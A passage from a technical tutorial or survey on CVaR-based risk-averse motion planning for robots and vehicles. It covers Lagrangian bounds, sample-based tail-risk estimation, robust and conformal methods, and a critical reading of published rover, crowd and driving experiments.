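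We use CVaR at α = 0.05 for both cost and fuel, so B's fuel counts as 32, and keep the tank at 25. With a penalty of λ per unit of fuel, the total is 40 + 20λ for A, 22 + 32λ for B and 28 + 24λ for C. The planner chooses B when λ is below 0.75, C when it is between 0.75 and 3, and A when it is above 3. A high enough penalty therefore sends the robot back through the gap, as a smaller tank does.

The lower bound is highest at λ = 0.75, where it is 46 − 0.75 × 25 = 27.25. The true answer is C, at 28. At λ = 0.75, B and C tie at 46, so the rule for extracting a policy may return B, which runs out of fuel one time in ten. Such ties are typical because the best λ is often where the planner switches between a policy that breaks the budget and one that doesn't. The recovered policy therefore needs a direct check against the budget, even under expected cost, where the bound is exact.

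### How loose the bound can be

On the routes, the gap of 0.75 comes entirely from exchanging the order. Subadditivity can produce a larger gap. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of a loss of 100 and a 5% chance of burning 100 extra units of fuel, and the two never happen together. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of each is 100. At a fuel price of 1, the combined charge is 100 with probability 10%. CVaR averages only the worst 5% of outcomes, so the combined CVaR is also 100, half the sum of the two separate CVaRs.

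Give the planner a second plan, which always costs 150 and burns no extra fuel, and a budget of 50 for the CVaR of extra fuel. The first plan breaks the budget, so the true answer is the second, at 150. For each price, this table shows the risk of each plan including the fuel charge, minus λβ:

| Fuel price λ | First plan, risks kept separate | First plan, risks combined | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
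| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 | 125 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 175 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The bound is the largest value that the smaller of the two plans' figures reaches as the Lagrange multiplier on fuel varies. With separate risks, the bound is 125, at a multiplier of 0.5. With combined risks, it is 100, at a multiplier of zero, so the method would treat fuel as not scarce and return the first plan, whose fuel risk is twice the budget.

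Neither gap makes the bound wrong. A lower bound of 100 on a true value of 150 is valid, but the operator can't use it to judge whether a given policy is good, and it gives little help in choosing one.

### A threshold the solver must not choose

To put CVaR into the risk Bellman inequality, Ahmadi and colleagues use the formula with a threshold, which they call ζ:

V(s) ≤ c(s,a) + λ d(s,a) + γ · min over ζ of { ζ + (1/α) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) max(V(s′) − ζ, 0) }.

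The right-hand side is the minimum of the expression over ζ, so the inequality has to hold for every ζ. Their conference paper moves this minimum into the overall minimisation over V and λ. The inequality then has to hold only for one ζ that the solver chooses, which is a much weaker requirement.

A model with a single state shows the effect. Each step costs 1, there is no fuel, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.2. Nothing is random, so the value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The printed program maximises V subject to

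V ≤ 1 + 0.95 × { ζ + 5 × max(V − ζ, 0) }.

At ζ = 0 this inequality becomes V ≤ 1 + 4.75V, which is true for every positive V, so the program has no finite maximum. The EVaR version treats its own ζ in the same way and is also unbounded for the same model.

The program also has too few variables, which points to the same fault. For the 20-by-20 grid it has 402 (400 cell values, the fuel price and a single threshold ζ). CVaR needs a separate threshold for each of the 3,200 pairs of cell and action, because each pair leads to a different distribution of next values.

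The published values are finite, presumably because the solver improves a starting guess through a series of convex approximations and stops at a local solution. But the printed constraints also allow values above the true one, so the figures marked "≥" are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. The error doesn't affect the derivation of the bound, because it enters only when CVaR or EVaR is formulated for the solver.

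The preprint of the longer paper, also attached to Ahmadi and colleagues' record in Caltech's library, still counts a single ζ. Ahmadi and colleagues published the article in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. Anyone who implements the method from the journal can first check that its formula gives 20 on the one-state test.

One fix is to use the adversary's form of CVaR, which puts a maximum over the multipliers ξ(s′) on the right-hand side. The constraint is then satisfied if it holds for at least one ξ, so the solver can choose ξ. In the one-state model the only possible multiplier is 1, and the program gives 20. The products of ξ and V make the problem non-convex, so a solver may still stop at a local solution, but every feasible point is now a valid lower bound.

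Choosing the threshold inside the solver is also sound when CVaR stands on the smaller side of the limit. For a fuel limit of the form

t + (1/α) E[max(F − t, 0)] ≤ 25,

where F is the fuel burned, finding one t that works is enough, because the CVaR is the smallest value of the left-hand side. The outer search over thresholds by Lee and colleagues relies on this for problems with CVaR in both the objective and the limits. They prove that it leaves no gap if, for thresholds in a region around the best ones, some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Earlier methods that apply CVaR to the total return, they note, have no such link to the original problem.

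Their guarantee covers the risk of single steps, but a tank limits total consumption. Suppose a robot burns 2 units per move until it arrives and nothing afterwards. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the worst fifth of its discounted steps consists entirely of moves if the mission has at least five. The step-based CVaR is then 2, whether the mission takes ten moves or fifty. A limit on this CVaR can cap the power the robot draws at any moment, but it does not keep the tank from running out.

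### Searching over the price

A designer can avoid the difficult program altogether, because for a fixed fuel price the problem is ordinary nested value iteration. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of prices that starts at zero.
2. For each price λ, run value iteration with c + λd as the cost of a step. This gives a value V from the starting cell and a policy.
3. Record V − λβ. Each of these numbers is a valid lower bound on the best achievable risk, so keep the highest.
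4. Evaluate the policy without the fuel charge. Compute the risk of its cost alone, and the distribution of its undiscounted fuel.
5. Among the policies that fit the tank, keep the one with the lowest risk.

In the route example, fuel penalties of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 select routes B, B, C, C and A. Route C passes the fuel check in step 4 with a risk of 28, and the best lower bound on this grid is 27, so no policy can improve on C by more than 1. This comparison is valid only if the check and the bound use the same limit. If step 4 tests real fuel while β limits discounted fuel, the bound does not apply to the real problem.

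For the rover grid, running 135 sweeps at each of 20 prices takes about nine million small tail averages, which a laptop computes quickly. Trying a grid of prices is safer than searching uphill. With the two plans above, the bound falls from 100 at a price of zero to 50 at a price of 1 and then rises to 75 at 1.5, so an uphill search that starts at 2 would stop at 75 and miss the 100. Under expected cost the bound has a single peak, so the usual rule works, which is to raise the price while the policy exceeds the budget and lower it while there is fuel to spare.

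The search also does better than the rule that extracts a policy at the best price. Value iteration at a price of 2 selects the second plan, which stays within the budget, whereas the rule returned the first plan at a price of zero.

A search over fuel prices can miss the best policy that fits the tank. If C's collision probability were 0.55%, its CVaR would rise to 35. C would still be the best route for a tank of 25 units, because A's CVaR is 40 and B may need 32 units. But the planner would switch directly from B to A at a price of 1.5, where A and B each total 70 and C totals 71. The search would return A, and the robot would drive through the gap with fuel to spare. If the remaining fuel is part of the state and running dry has an infinite cost, the planner rules out B because it might run dry, and chooses C over A because C has the lower CVaR.

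## Estimating tail risk from samples while the robot moves

Every CVaR in the route example so far has come from a known distribution of costs. A robot among pedestrians and cars doesn't have that distribution. It has a predictor, a program that produces plausible futures one at a time, and a fraction of a second to compare several paths. Online planners therefore estimate CVaR by simulation:

1. Draw N possible futures from the predictor, each with a position for every nearby road user over the next few seconds.
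2. Compute the cost of each candidate path in each future.
3. Sort the N costs of each path from highest to lowest.
4. Average the highest αN of them, counting only part of the last one if αN is not a whole number.
5. Follow the path with the lowest average for a moment, then start again.

### What 100 simulations show about a 1% collision

With 100 simulations and α = 0.05, the estimate for route A rests on five costs. Its value depends on how many of the 100 simulated trips end in a collision:

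| Simulated collisions | Probability | Estimated CVaR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 20 | A |
| 1 | 37% | 40 | B |
| 2 | 18% | 60 | B |
| 3 or more | 8% | 80 to 120 | B |

The true CVaR is 40, and the estimates average close to that over many batches. But the planner acts on a single batch, and more than a third of the time the estimate for route A from that batch equals the cost of a safe trip.

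Replanning makes this worse if the robot cannot back out of the gap. If the planner draws five fresh batches of simulations as the robot approaches, there is a 90% chance that at least one batch contains no collision, and one such batch is enough to send the robot in. Pooling the five batches cuts the chance of seeing no collision to 0.7%, as long as the scene has not changed. The planner needs 299 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

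The planner *RCSP* follows the procedure above. It predicts the motion of nearby obstacles with a short list of models, such as standing still, moving at constant speed, yielding and behaving aggressively. After each observation, it updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule and samples futures from the weighted mixture. A final safety check replaces any command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

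The paper also bounds the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all candidate commands are within

(B/α) · √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N )

of the model's true CVaR, where B is the range of the risk score and K the number of commands. For two routes with a range of 100, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound at N = 100 is 296, nearly three times the whole range. It takes about 27,000 simulations to bring it down to 18, the difference between the CVaRs of A and B. The formula has to cover every possible distribution, so it overstates the number needed for this one.

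In 60 simulated runs through narrow passages with moving obstacles, *RCSP* reached the goal every time without a collision, taking 536 milliseconds per decision. A variant that used the plain average instead of CVaR collided once. A variant that kept CVaR but dropped the safety check collided in 47% of runs, so the check contributed far more to the result than the risk measure did. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles, *RCSP* succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 97% and 93% for two long-established local planners.

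The error bound assumes that real obstacles move as the weighted mixture predicts. If none of the models is right, the updates favour the one that predicts best, which can gain nearly all the weight and still be wrong. One warning sign is weights that never settle, as happened on DynaBARN. A more general check is to log where each real outcome ranks among the simulated ones. With a correct predictor, the real outcome falls among the worst 5% of simulated outcomes about one time in 20. If that happens one time in seven, the simulation understates the tail risk.

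### How rare real crashes are

A 1% collision probability is very high by road standards. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

The *rule of three* gives the test distance needed to verify such rates. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This gives the earlier figures of 3% after 100 clean trips and 0.3% after 1,000. Showing that a death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles therefore takes about 273 million miles without a death.

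Waymo's taxis had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Even if nobody had died in a crash on any of those miles, the rule would only give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes rural highways, where Waymo's taxis mostly do not drive.

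Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo's statement, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, regardless of fault. Crashes with an airbag deployment and crashes with any injury were both down 82%. Waymo's own page equates the 94% with 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers over the same distance and about 3 for Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives 45, along with 306 fewer airbag crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes. These counts yield approximate human rates:

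| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death, US average for 2025 | 1.1 | 273 million |
| Serious-injury crash, human drivers in Waymo's areas | 23 | 13 million |
| Airbag crash, same areas | 170 | 1.8 million |
| Any-injury crash, same areas | 390 | 0.8 million |

With about 3 serious-injury crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 8, far below 50. The record therefore supports a lower rate of serious injury, but it is too short to determine the death rate.

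Estimating the risk of a single planned path is much harder than estimating a fleet's crash rate. A 4-second plan at 30 miles per hour covers about 54 metres. At the human crash rate, about one such plan in 130 million ends in a serious-injury crash, so the planner would need about 400 million simulated futures per path to have a good chance of seeing one. Danger is concentrated in a few moments, when the probability might be 1 in 1,000, but the planner would still need 3,000 futures per path.

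### Scoring near misses

Each simulation gives a planner more information if the loss is a distance instead of just whether the robot collided. Suppose the robot's clearance in the gap, its distance to the nearest obstacle, is normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A clearance below zero is a collision, and its probability is again 1%. The average clearance over the worst 5% of trips is 0.08 m.

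Suppose the operator requires at least 0.2 m on that measure. In a batch of 100 simulations, the five closest passes nearly always include some bad ones, whether or not any end in a collision, and the estimate wrongly approves the gap in about 6% of batches. The error rate was 37% when each simulation recorded only whether the robot collided.

The designer has to choose the scale of the loss. The loss should keep growing after contact, because plain distance is zero for both a light touch and a deep overlap. Distance also doesn't depend on speed, so passing a cyclist at 20 cm gives the same loss at walking pace as at 50 km/h unless the designer adds a speed term.

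Near misses are informative about collisions only when both have the same causes. If most collisions come from a sensor that drops out completely, clearances on ordinary trips will look safe until the crash.

### Simulating more collisions than would occur

*Importance sampling* makes the simulator produce the rare event more often, then weights the trips to correct for this. Suppose 20% of simulated trips on route A end in a collision instead of 1%. Each collision gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and each safe trip a weight of 0.99/0.80 = 1.24. For a batch of 100 trips, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with these weights gives an estimated CVaR of 20 plus the number of simulated collisions. This estimate is usually between 32 and 48, and the chance of a batch without any collision is negligible.

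The 20% comes from CVaR at α = 0.05, which raises the probability of a 1% collision to 20%. In general, the designer has to choose which causes of collisions to make more frequent in the simulation, such as a wheel slip or a car that brakes late. Any cause the designer leaves out stays as rare in the simulation as before, and the estimate misses it.

Importance sampling also does not correct the predictor's error. The weights use the predicted 1%, so if the true probability is 3%, the estimate still centres on 40, although the true CVaR is 80.

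A planner can also avoid the shortage of samples by computing collision risk without sampling. Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, note that computing CVaR may be too slow for real-time use. They start from a probability map for each obstacle at each moment, add the maps together and integrate the total over a disc that follows the car. The integral can register one-in-a-million events that would not appear in any practical sample. Smoothing the maps well cut their solver's computing load by up to 50%.

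They call the result the expected number of collisions. Because the integral also runs over time, it is actually the expected time that obstacles spend inside the disc, so an operator who wants a count has to divide it by the typical duration of an obstacle's stay. The method takes the maps as given, so any error in them carries over to the result. Obstacles appearing in areas to which the maps gave almost no probability would be a sign of such an error.

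### An ambiguity set around the samples

The remedies so far address having too few samples from a good predictor, while *distributionally robust* CVaR also allows for errors in the predictor. The planner takes the worst CVaR over an *ambiguity set* of distributions close to the sampled one. Ordinary CVaR only reweights outcomes that the model contains, but recent planners define the set by *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of ε metres, the set includes distributions whose obstacle positions are shifted by up to ε on average, even to places where no sample lies.

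The adversary does best by spending the whole allowance on the worst fraction α of the samples, which lets it move each of them by ε/α. A shift of one metre changes the clearance by at most one metre, so

worst-case CVaR ≤ CVaR of the samples + ε/α.

*DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) builds this bound into a controller that works by random trial. At each step it tries 1,200 random variations of its current plan, scores them and averages them, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight. For every step of every variation, it compares the robot's position with 10 predicted positions of each obstacle. The CVaR is taken over the worst 5% of clearance losses (α = 0.95 in the paper's notation). Since 5% of 10 samples is half a sample, the estimated CVaR is the worst of the ten losses. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples comes from the worst 5% of the predicted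 distribution.

In a simulated roundabout, small vehicles 0.8 m long followed recorded paths, and the controller updated its predictions only every 0.4 seconds. An earlier risk-aware controller, RA-MPPI, served as a comparison:

| Controller | Correction or margin | Collisions in 100 runs | Cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | none | 100 | – |
| RA-MPPI | none | 52 | 6.7 |
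| RA-MPPI | fixed margin of 1.88 m | 0 | 9.9 |
| DR2-MPPI | ε = 0 | 67 | 6.8 |
| DR2-MPPI | ε = 0.094 m | 0 | 7.3 |

The correction is 0.094/0.05 = 1.88 m, the same for every candidate plan, so it works exactly like a fixed safety margin. Adding that margin to RA-MPPI also removed every collision. The new controller's advantage was a lower cost, because it gave up less progress for the same margin. The new controller penalises plans that break the margin but does not forbid them, and the closest approach in a run averaged 0.77 m.

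In a simulation with small quadrotors, the correction cut the number of runs with a collision from 37 in 100 to one. On real quadrotors, which met four times per run, it fell from three in five to none. Five runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 45%.

The guarantee holds if the true distribution of obstacle positions lies within ε of the samples. Beklaryan and colleagues chose ε by trying values until the collision rate looked acceptable, so they claim no statistical guarantee. They recommend setting ε from prediction errors on held-out data. If ε were too small, the shift needed to match the predicted positions to the real ones in those data would average more than ε over many similar situations.

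### Errors in the car's own motion

*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the ambiguity set around a different error, the difference between the car's position as predicted by a simplified model and its actual position. At every step the controller measures this error, adds it to a list of recent errors and drops the oldest. It then looks for steering and acceleration that keep the car out of each obstacle's safety zone with probability at least 90% for every distribution near that of the logged errors. As in DR2-MPPI, this requirement becomes a limit on CVaR plus the radius divided by the tail fraction.

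In simulations of a 1:43 scale racing car, the same controller without the ambiguity set passed within 4 mm of obstacles. With random position errors of up to 5 mm, it crashed in all 40 trials. The robust version cleared the obstacles by 1.5 to 3.5 cm on average, but its calculations took about 10 milliseconds per step instead of 5. Fang and colleagues plot a successful run of the robust version under the same random errors but do not give a comparable crash count. With the robust controller, a 1:5 scale vehicle also steered around a box that it hit with the ordinary controller.

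These clearances depend on a penalty weight in the objective as well as on the ambiguity set. With the radius and the 90% held fixed, changing that weight raised the average clearance at one obstacle from 1.9 to 3.5 cm.

The method does not account for errors in predicting other road users. Most of the tests used stationary obstacles, and the controller takes their positions from its sensors. If a pedestrian steps out, the clearance can disappear while the errors in the car's own motion stay small. A designer should therefore log both, and treat small motion errors with vanishing clearance as a sign that the set covers the wrong uncertainty.

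### Calibrating on what happened

*Conformal calibration* corrects a planner's forecasts with its own past errors, without assuming that the predictor is any good. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply it to recorded drives from nuPlan, a collection of city driving. Their procedure is:

1. Fix the whole planner, including the predictor and the rule that picks one of 15 candidate paths.
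2. For each of 150 recorded drives, let it choose a 4-second path and forecast the smallest clearance along it.
3. Compare the forecast with the clearance from the recorded movements of everyone nearby, and note by how much it was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 150 errors and take the 136th smallest as the correction q.
5. On a new drive, subtract q from the forecast. The result is a certified minimum clearance.

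If the new drive is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 151 drives is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 151. That error is therefore at or below q with probability at least 136/151, about 90%.

Chang and Ahmed compared a forecast based on a single predicted future with one that averages the worst 10% or 30% of sampled futures (CVaR). At the 90% level, the single prediction needed a correction of 1.43 m, and only 69% of the test drives kept a certified clearance of zero or more. With CVaR, the correction was 0.03 m for both tail fractions, and 87% of drives kept a certified clearance of zero or more. The real clearance was at least the certified one in 93% to 97% of the 150 test drives. Calibration provided the guarantee, and CVaR made it usable by removing most of the large optimistic errors beforehand.

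With CVaR, 3 of the 150 test drives received a certificate of no contact and then had an overlap. The single prediction had 1 such case, but it certified fewer drives. The 90% figure applies to one 4-second plan per drive, because each recorded drive contributed only one.

The method assumes nothing about how other road users behave, but it requires future drives to resemble the calibration drives. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single prediction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. A fleet calibrated in Pittsburgh and moved to Singapore would therefore certify clearances that are far too large. Actual clearances would fall below the certified value on clearly more than 10% of new drives, so an operator should keep counting these cases after deployment.

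Driving the chosen path can break the assumption, because the recorded cars and pedestrians reacted to a human driver, while those in live traffic would react to the planner. Chang and Ahmed do not extend the guarantee to that case. When they let an uncalibrated version of the forecast overrule the planner in 50 simulated scenarios, the collision score did not change.

This method also needs more data as the target miss rate falls. To certify clearances with a miss rate of η, it needs at least 1/η − 1 calibration drives. With fewer, the correction is infinite and the method cannot certify any path. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 drives, and with 150 drives the lowest miss rate the method can certify is one in 151.

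## Testing a risk-averse planner and reading published comparisons

Calibration measures how far an operator can trust a planner's forecasts, but not whether a risk-averse planner makes better choices than an ordinary one. Researchers test that by running both planners on the same missions and counting collisions. In most published comparisons the risk-averse planner does better, often by a wide margin. Much of that margin depends on how the researchers set up the ordinary planner, which they seldom gave a realistic collision penalty or a model that allows for map errors.

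### Moved obstacles on a large grid

Chow and colleagues designed a test that later rover papers copied. A vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, starting 48 cells from its goal. It moves to one of four neighbouring cells at a cost of 1, but on 5% of moves it ends up in a random neighbouring cell instead. A collision has a cost of 40 and ends the run. They computed two policies on the nominal map, a risk-neutral one and one that minimises CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle one cell with 50% probability, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

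| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR (α = 0.11) | 5 | 18.878 |

The CVaR policy cut the failure rate from at least 30% to about 1%, and its successful runs cost only 4% more on average. The 4% understates the extra distance because the costs are discounted. The shortest route takes 48 moves at a cost of 1 each, so an average near 18 must be a discounted total. At γ = 0.95, a run of n moves costs 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), so the two averages correspond to roughly 46 and 56 moves. (The conversion is only approximate, since 46 is below the minimum of 48.) The CVaR policy therefore drove about a fifth farther, and a vehicle following it would burn correspondingly more fuel.

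The averages also leave out the failed runs, which understates the cost of the policy with more failures. A crash after t moves costs 20 + 20 × 0.95ᵗ in this model, or about 26 halfway along the route. If every crash happened there, the average over all 400 runs would be about 20.4 for the risk-neutral policy and 19.0 for the CVaR policy. The CVaR policy therefore probably had the lower expected cost on the altered maps as well. A risk-neutral planner that allowed for moved obstacles would have chosen it, so the experiment mainly measures the cost of ignoring map errors.

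Chow and colleagues did not test a higher collision penalty. For a single rare collision, CVaR at α = 0.11 has the same effect as raising the penalty from 40 to about 360. Ordinary value iteration can solve the problem with the higher penalty, while their algorithm took about two hours.

The 400 runs are also not independent, because if a rock has moved onto the planned route, most of the 20 runs on that map will fail. More than 120 failures must come from at least seven maps, while five failures could all come from one. In that extreme case, seven of the 20 maps are bad for one policy and one is bad for the other, and two equally safe policies would show a gap that large by chance about 4% of the time. The CVaR policy is very probably safer on this grid, but the test covers only one layout, one start, one goal and one cautious value of α.

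### Two rover experiments

Ahmadi and colleagues published two rover experiments with different settings. In the conference paper, Ahmadi and colleagues set α to 0.15 and let each movable obstacle shift by one cell with probability 0.2. They ran each policy 100 times per grid and counted a run as a failure if the rover hit something:

| Grid | Movable obstacles | Expected cost | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
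| 10 × 10 | 3 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 15 × 15 | 6 | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 9 | 21% | 5% | 2% |

For the longer paper, Ahmadi and colleagues raised the shift probability to 0.3, tried two values of α and added a larger grid. They also tested a version in which the rover cannot observe the obstacles' positions directly:

| Grid | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 0.7 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | EVaR, α = 0.7 | EVaR, α = 0.2 |
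|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 11% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 15 × 15 | 23% | 18% | 5% | 11% | 3% |
| 20 × 20 | 33% | 19% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| 30 × 30 | 41% | 32% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| 10 × 10, hidden obstacles | 15% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 × 20, hidden obstacles | 37% | 22% | 16% | 11% | 6% |

The settings for the hidden-obstacle tests are uncertain because Ahmadi and colleagues describe them with α = 0.15 and 8 or 16 movable obstacles, but label the results with α = 0.7 and 0.2 and with 3 or 9 obstacles.

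In all nine rows of the two tables, the planner fails most often with expected cost, less often with CVaR at the smaller α, and least often with EVaR at the same α. There is therefore little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on several choices.

In the longer paper, a collision costs 10, as much as five moves. This replaces the usual cost of 2 for entering a cell, so hitting a rock adds only 8. By the break-even rule, a risk-neutral planner should then accept up to a 25% chance of a collision to save a single move, and a planner that optimises these costs correctly will collide often. At α = 0.2, CVaR can give a collision on the next move five times its normal weight. A fairer baseline would have been expected cost with a collision penalty that adds 40 instead of 8.

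The baseline also could not plan for map errors, because the obstacles moved only in the test, as in Chow and colleagues' experiment. A risk-neutral policy with a higher penalty, or one computed over several maps, might also have stayed farther from the rocks.

In the conference paper, the objective counts only collisions, and fuel appears only in the budget. Discounted fuel cannot exceed 40 in these tests, so the two papers' budgets of 50, 200 and 600 never bind. On the conference paper's 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids, using fuel therefore carries no penalty, and the rover's only reason to head for the goal is that it can no longer hit anything there.

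The conference paper's planned value for expected cost on the 20-by-20 grid is 8.98. With a cost of 10 per collision and none for movement, that implies at least 0.9 collisions per run, but only 21% of the test runs had a collision. These figures are consistent only if the runs with collisions averaged more than four each, or if the objective included some other cost, such as fuel.

The budget of 10 on the 15-by-15 grid allows about five moves. The linear program for expected cost returned a finite value, so some policy must have met the budget it used. Either the goal was about five moves from the start, or the program used a different budget.

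Counting only collisions as failures hides another drawback of caution, because a rover that circled on open ground until the simulation stopped would count as a success. Neither paper's results include the share of runs that reached the goal, the average route length or the fuel burned.

### How much 100 runs can show

A failure rate from 100 runs has a wide margin of error. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range that also works for small counts, is

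( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

On the 10-by-10 grid in the longer paper, expected cost failed in 11% of runs (interval 6% to 19%) and CVaR at α = 0.7 in 8% (interval 4% to 15%). Two equally safe policies would differ by three points or more about half the time by chance alone. Detecting a true difference between 11% and 8% with 80% probability would take about 1,500 runs per policy.

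On the 30-by-30 grid, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between expected cost (41%) and CVaR at α = 0.2 (22%) less than once in 100 tries, and a gap as large as the one between CVaR and EVaR (10%) about once in 50. These calculations account only for random slips and shifts on one random layout. Ahmadi and colleagues used one layout per grid size, and a second layout could change all the rates.

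The planned values are less reliable than the failure counts. EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same α, and Ahmadi and colleagues state that their values respect this order. On the 20-by-20 grid at α = 0.2, however, CVaR is 25.63 and EVaR is 24.08. Reducing α also never reduces EVaR, yet on the same grid EVaR falls from 29.89 at α = 0.7 to 24.08 at α = 0.2. The 24.08 is probably far too low. The solver may stop at a local solution, and a loose bound on one problem can then fall below a tighter bound on another.

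Planned values can also be far above anything that happens in the test. The EVaR value on the 30-by-30 grid is 63.04. A rover that never hits anything cannot accumulate a cost above 40, so this value is equivalent to about three immediate collisions per run. In the test, 10 runs in 100 had a collision. The planned value is so high because nested risk assumes bad luck again at every step.

### Cars, crowds and boulder fields

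More recent studies replace the grid with continuous motion. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) simulates a car that meets one, two or three pedestrians, whose measured positions can be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines camera, lidar and radio readings of a pedestrian's position and varies the errors in them. Both studies use a safety filter that changes the planner's steering and acceleration as little as possible while keeping a CVaR limit on how quickly the car may use up its safety margin.

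In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how much a patch of off-road ground will deform a tyre, depending on the direction of approach. The direction matters because a boulder may be passable from one side and wreck a wheel from the other. Their planner adds the CVaR of the predicted deformation at each step to its cost. The crowd simulation by Wang and colleagues compared fixed and learned values of α among 20 moving obstacles.

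| Study and test | Comparison method succeeded | CVaR method succeeded | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, position errors up to 5 m, 300 runs | 67% | 98% | none |
| Chang and colleagues, accurate sensors, 100 runs | 100% | 100% | none |
| The same car, inaccurate GPS, 100 runs | 67% | 97% | one trajectory |
| The same car, inaccurate GPS and biased radio, 100 runs | 92% | 100% | none |
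| Dong and colleagues, 40 m boulder field | 73% | 91% | demonstration |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed α in a crowd, 500 runs | 57% | 55% | none |

In the test with 5-metre position errors, the comparison method treats every measured position as exact, so the gap between 67% and 98% includes the benefit of accounting for measurement error at all. A simple safety margin of a few metres would have been a natural comparison, since a fixed margin removed every collision in the simulated roundabout described earlier.

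The sensor-fusion study has a cleaner comparison. Chang and colleagues also ran their method with an ordinary filter in place of the CVaR one, keeping everything else the same. That version succeeded in 90%, 75% and 90% of runs in the three conditions, compared with 100%, 97% and 100% with the CVaR filter. The gain of 22 percentage points with inaccurate GPS therefore came from the CVaR filter.

The same study shows how much one fixed scenario can affect a result. With inaccurate GPS, the comparison method failed in 33% of runs, but when the radio readings also became biased by 1 metre, it failed in only 8%. The added error probably made the car safer because the pedestrian crossed on the same path every time and the bias always pointed the same way, which moved the car's estimate to the safe side. Varying the direction of the crossing would have exposed this. Chang and colleagues also exclude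 late detections and pedestrians who appear suddenly at close range, where the filter may have no solution, although many real collisions begin that way.

A published comparison can also handicap a rival method by accident. In the position-error study by Chang and colleagues, a filter that adapts its level of caution, based on the 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, succeeded in 84% of runs. Chang and colleagues define the level as a confidence level, so 95% means averaging the worst 5% of outcomes. The adaptive filter chooses among values from 0.01 to 0.50, which are tail fractions in the original method, so 0.01 means averaging the worst 1%. If the code follows the definition in Chang and colleagues' paper, the adaptive filter always averaged at least the worst half of outcomes, and at 0.01 it averaged nearly all of them. This mix-up may explain its poor result.

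The 18-point gain in the boulder field is weak evidence about CVaR in particular, because it could come entirely from Dong and colleagues' main innovation, predicting risk separately for each direction of approach. Their planner also adds up the CVaRs of the separate steps. By subadditivity, this sum is at least as large as the CVaR of the total deformation. It treats the worst deformations at each step as if they all happened on the same run.

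### What caution cost

The always-on CVaR filter in the position-error study reached 98%, but in its successful runs the car's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 11.3 metres, where the designers wanted 5.8. Each step took 56 milliseconds to compute. Chang and colleagues note that such filters run 20 to 50 times per second, which allows at most 50 milliseconds per step.

Chang and colleagues therefore switch the CVaR filter on only when needed. A monitor counts how many of the last five steps had too little safety margin. One version switches to the CVaR filter after a single such step. It succeeded in 96% of runs, with an average closest approach of 8.3 metres and 26 milliseconds per step. Its two-point loss against the always-on filter is within the noise of 300 runs. A second version also requires that the ordinary filter has no solution before switching, and its success rate fell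 to 94%, a drop larger than the noise. In a separate set of 300 runs per setting, the first version used the CVaR filter on fewer than 3% of steps and still succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs.

A fixed CVaR limit did not help in the crowd. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the collisions to moments when the obstacles left the robot no control that satisfied its limits. A more cautious limit makes such moments more likely, as it did in their earlier simulations.

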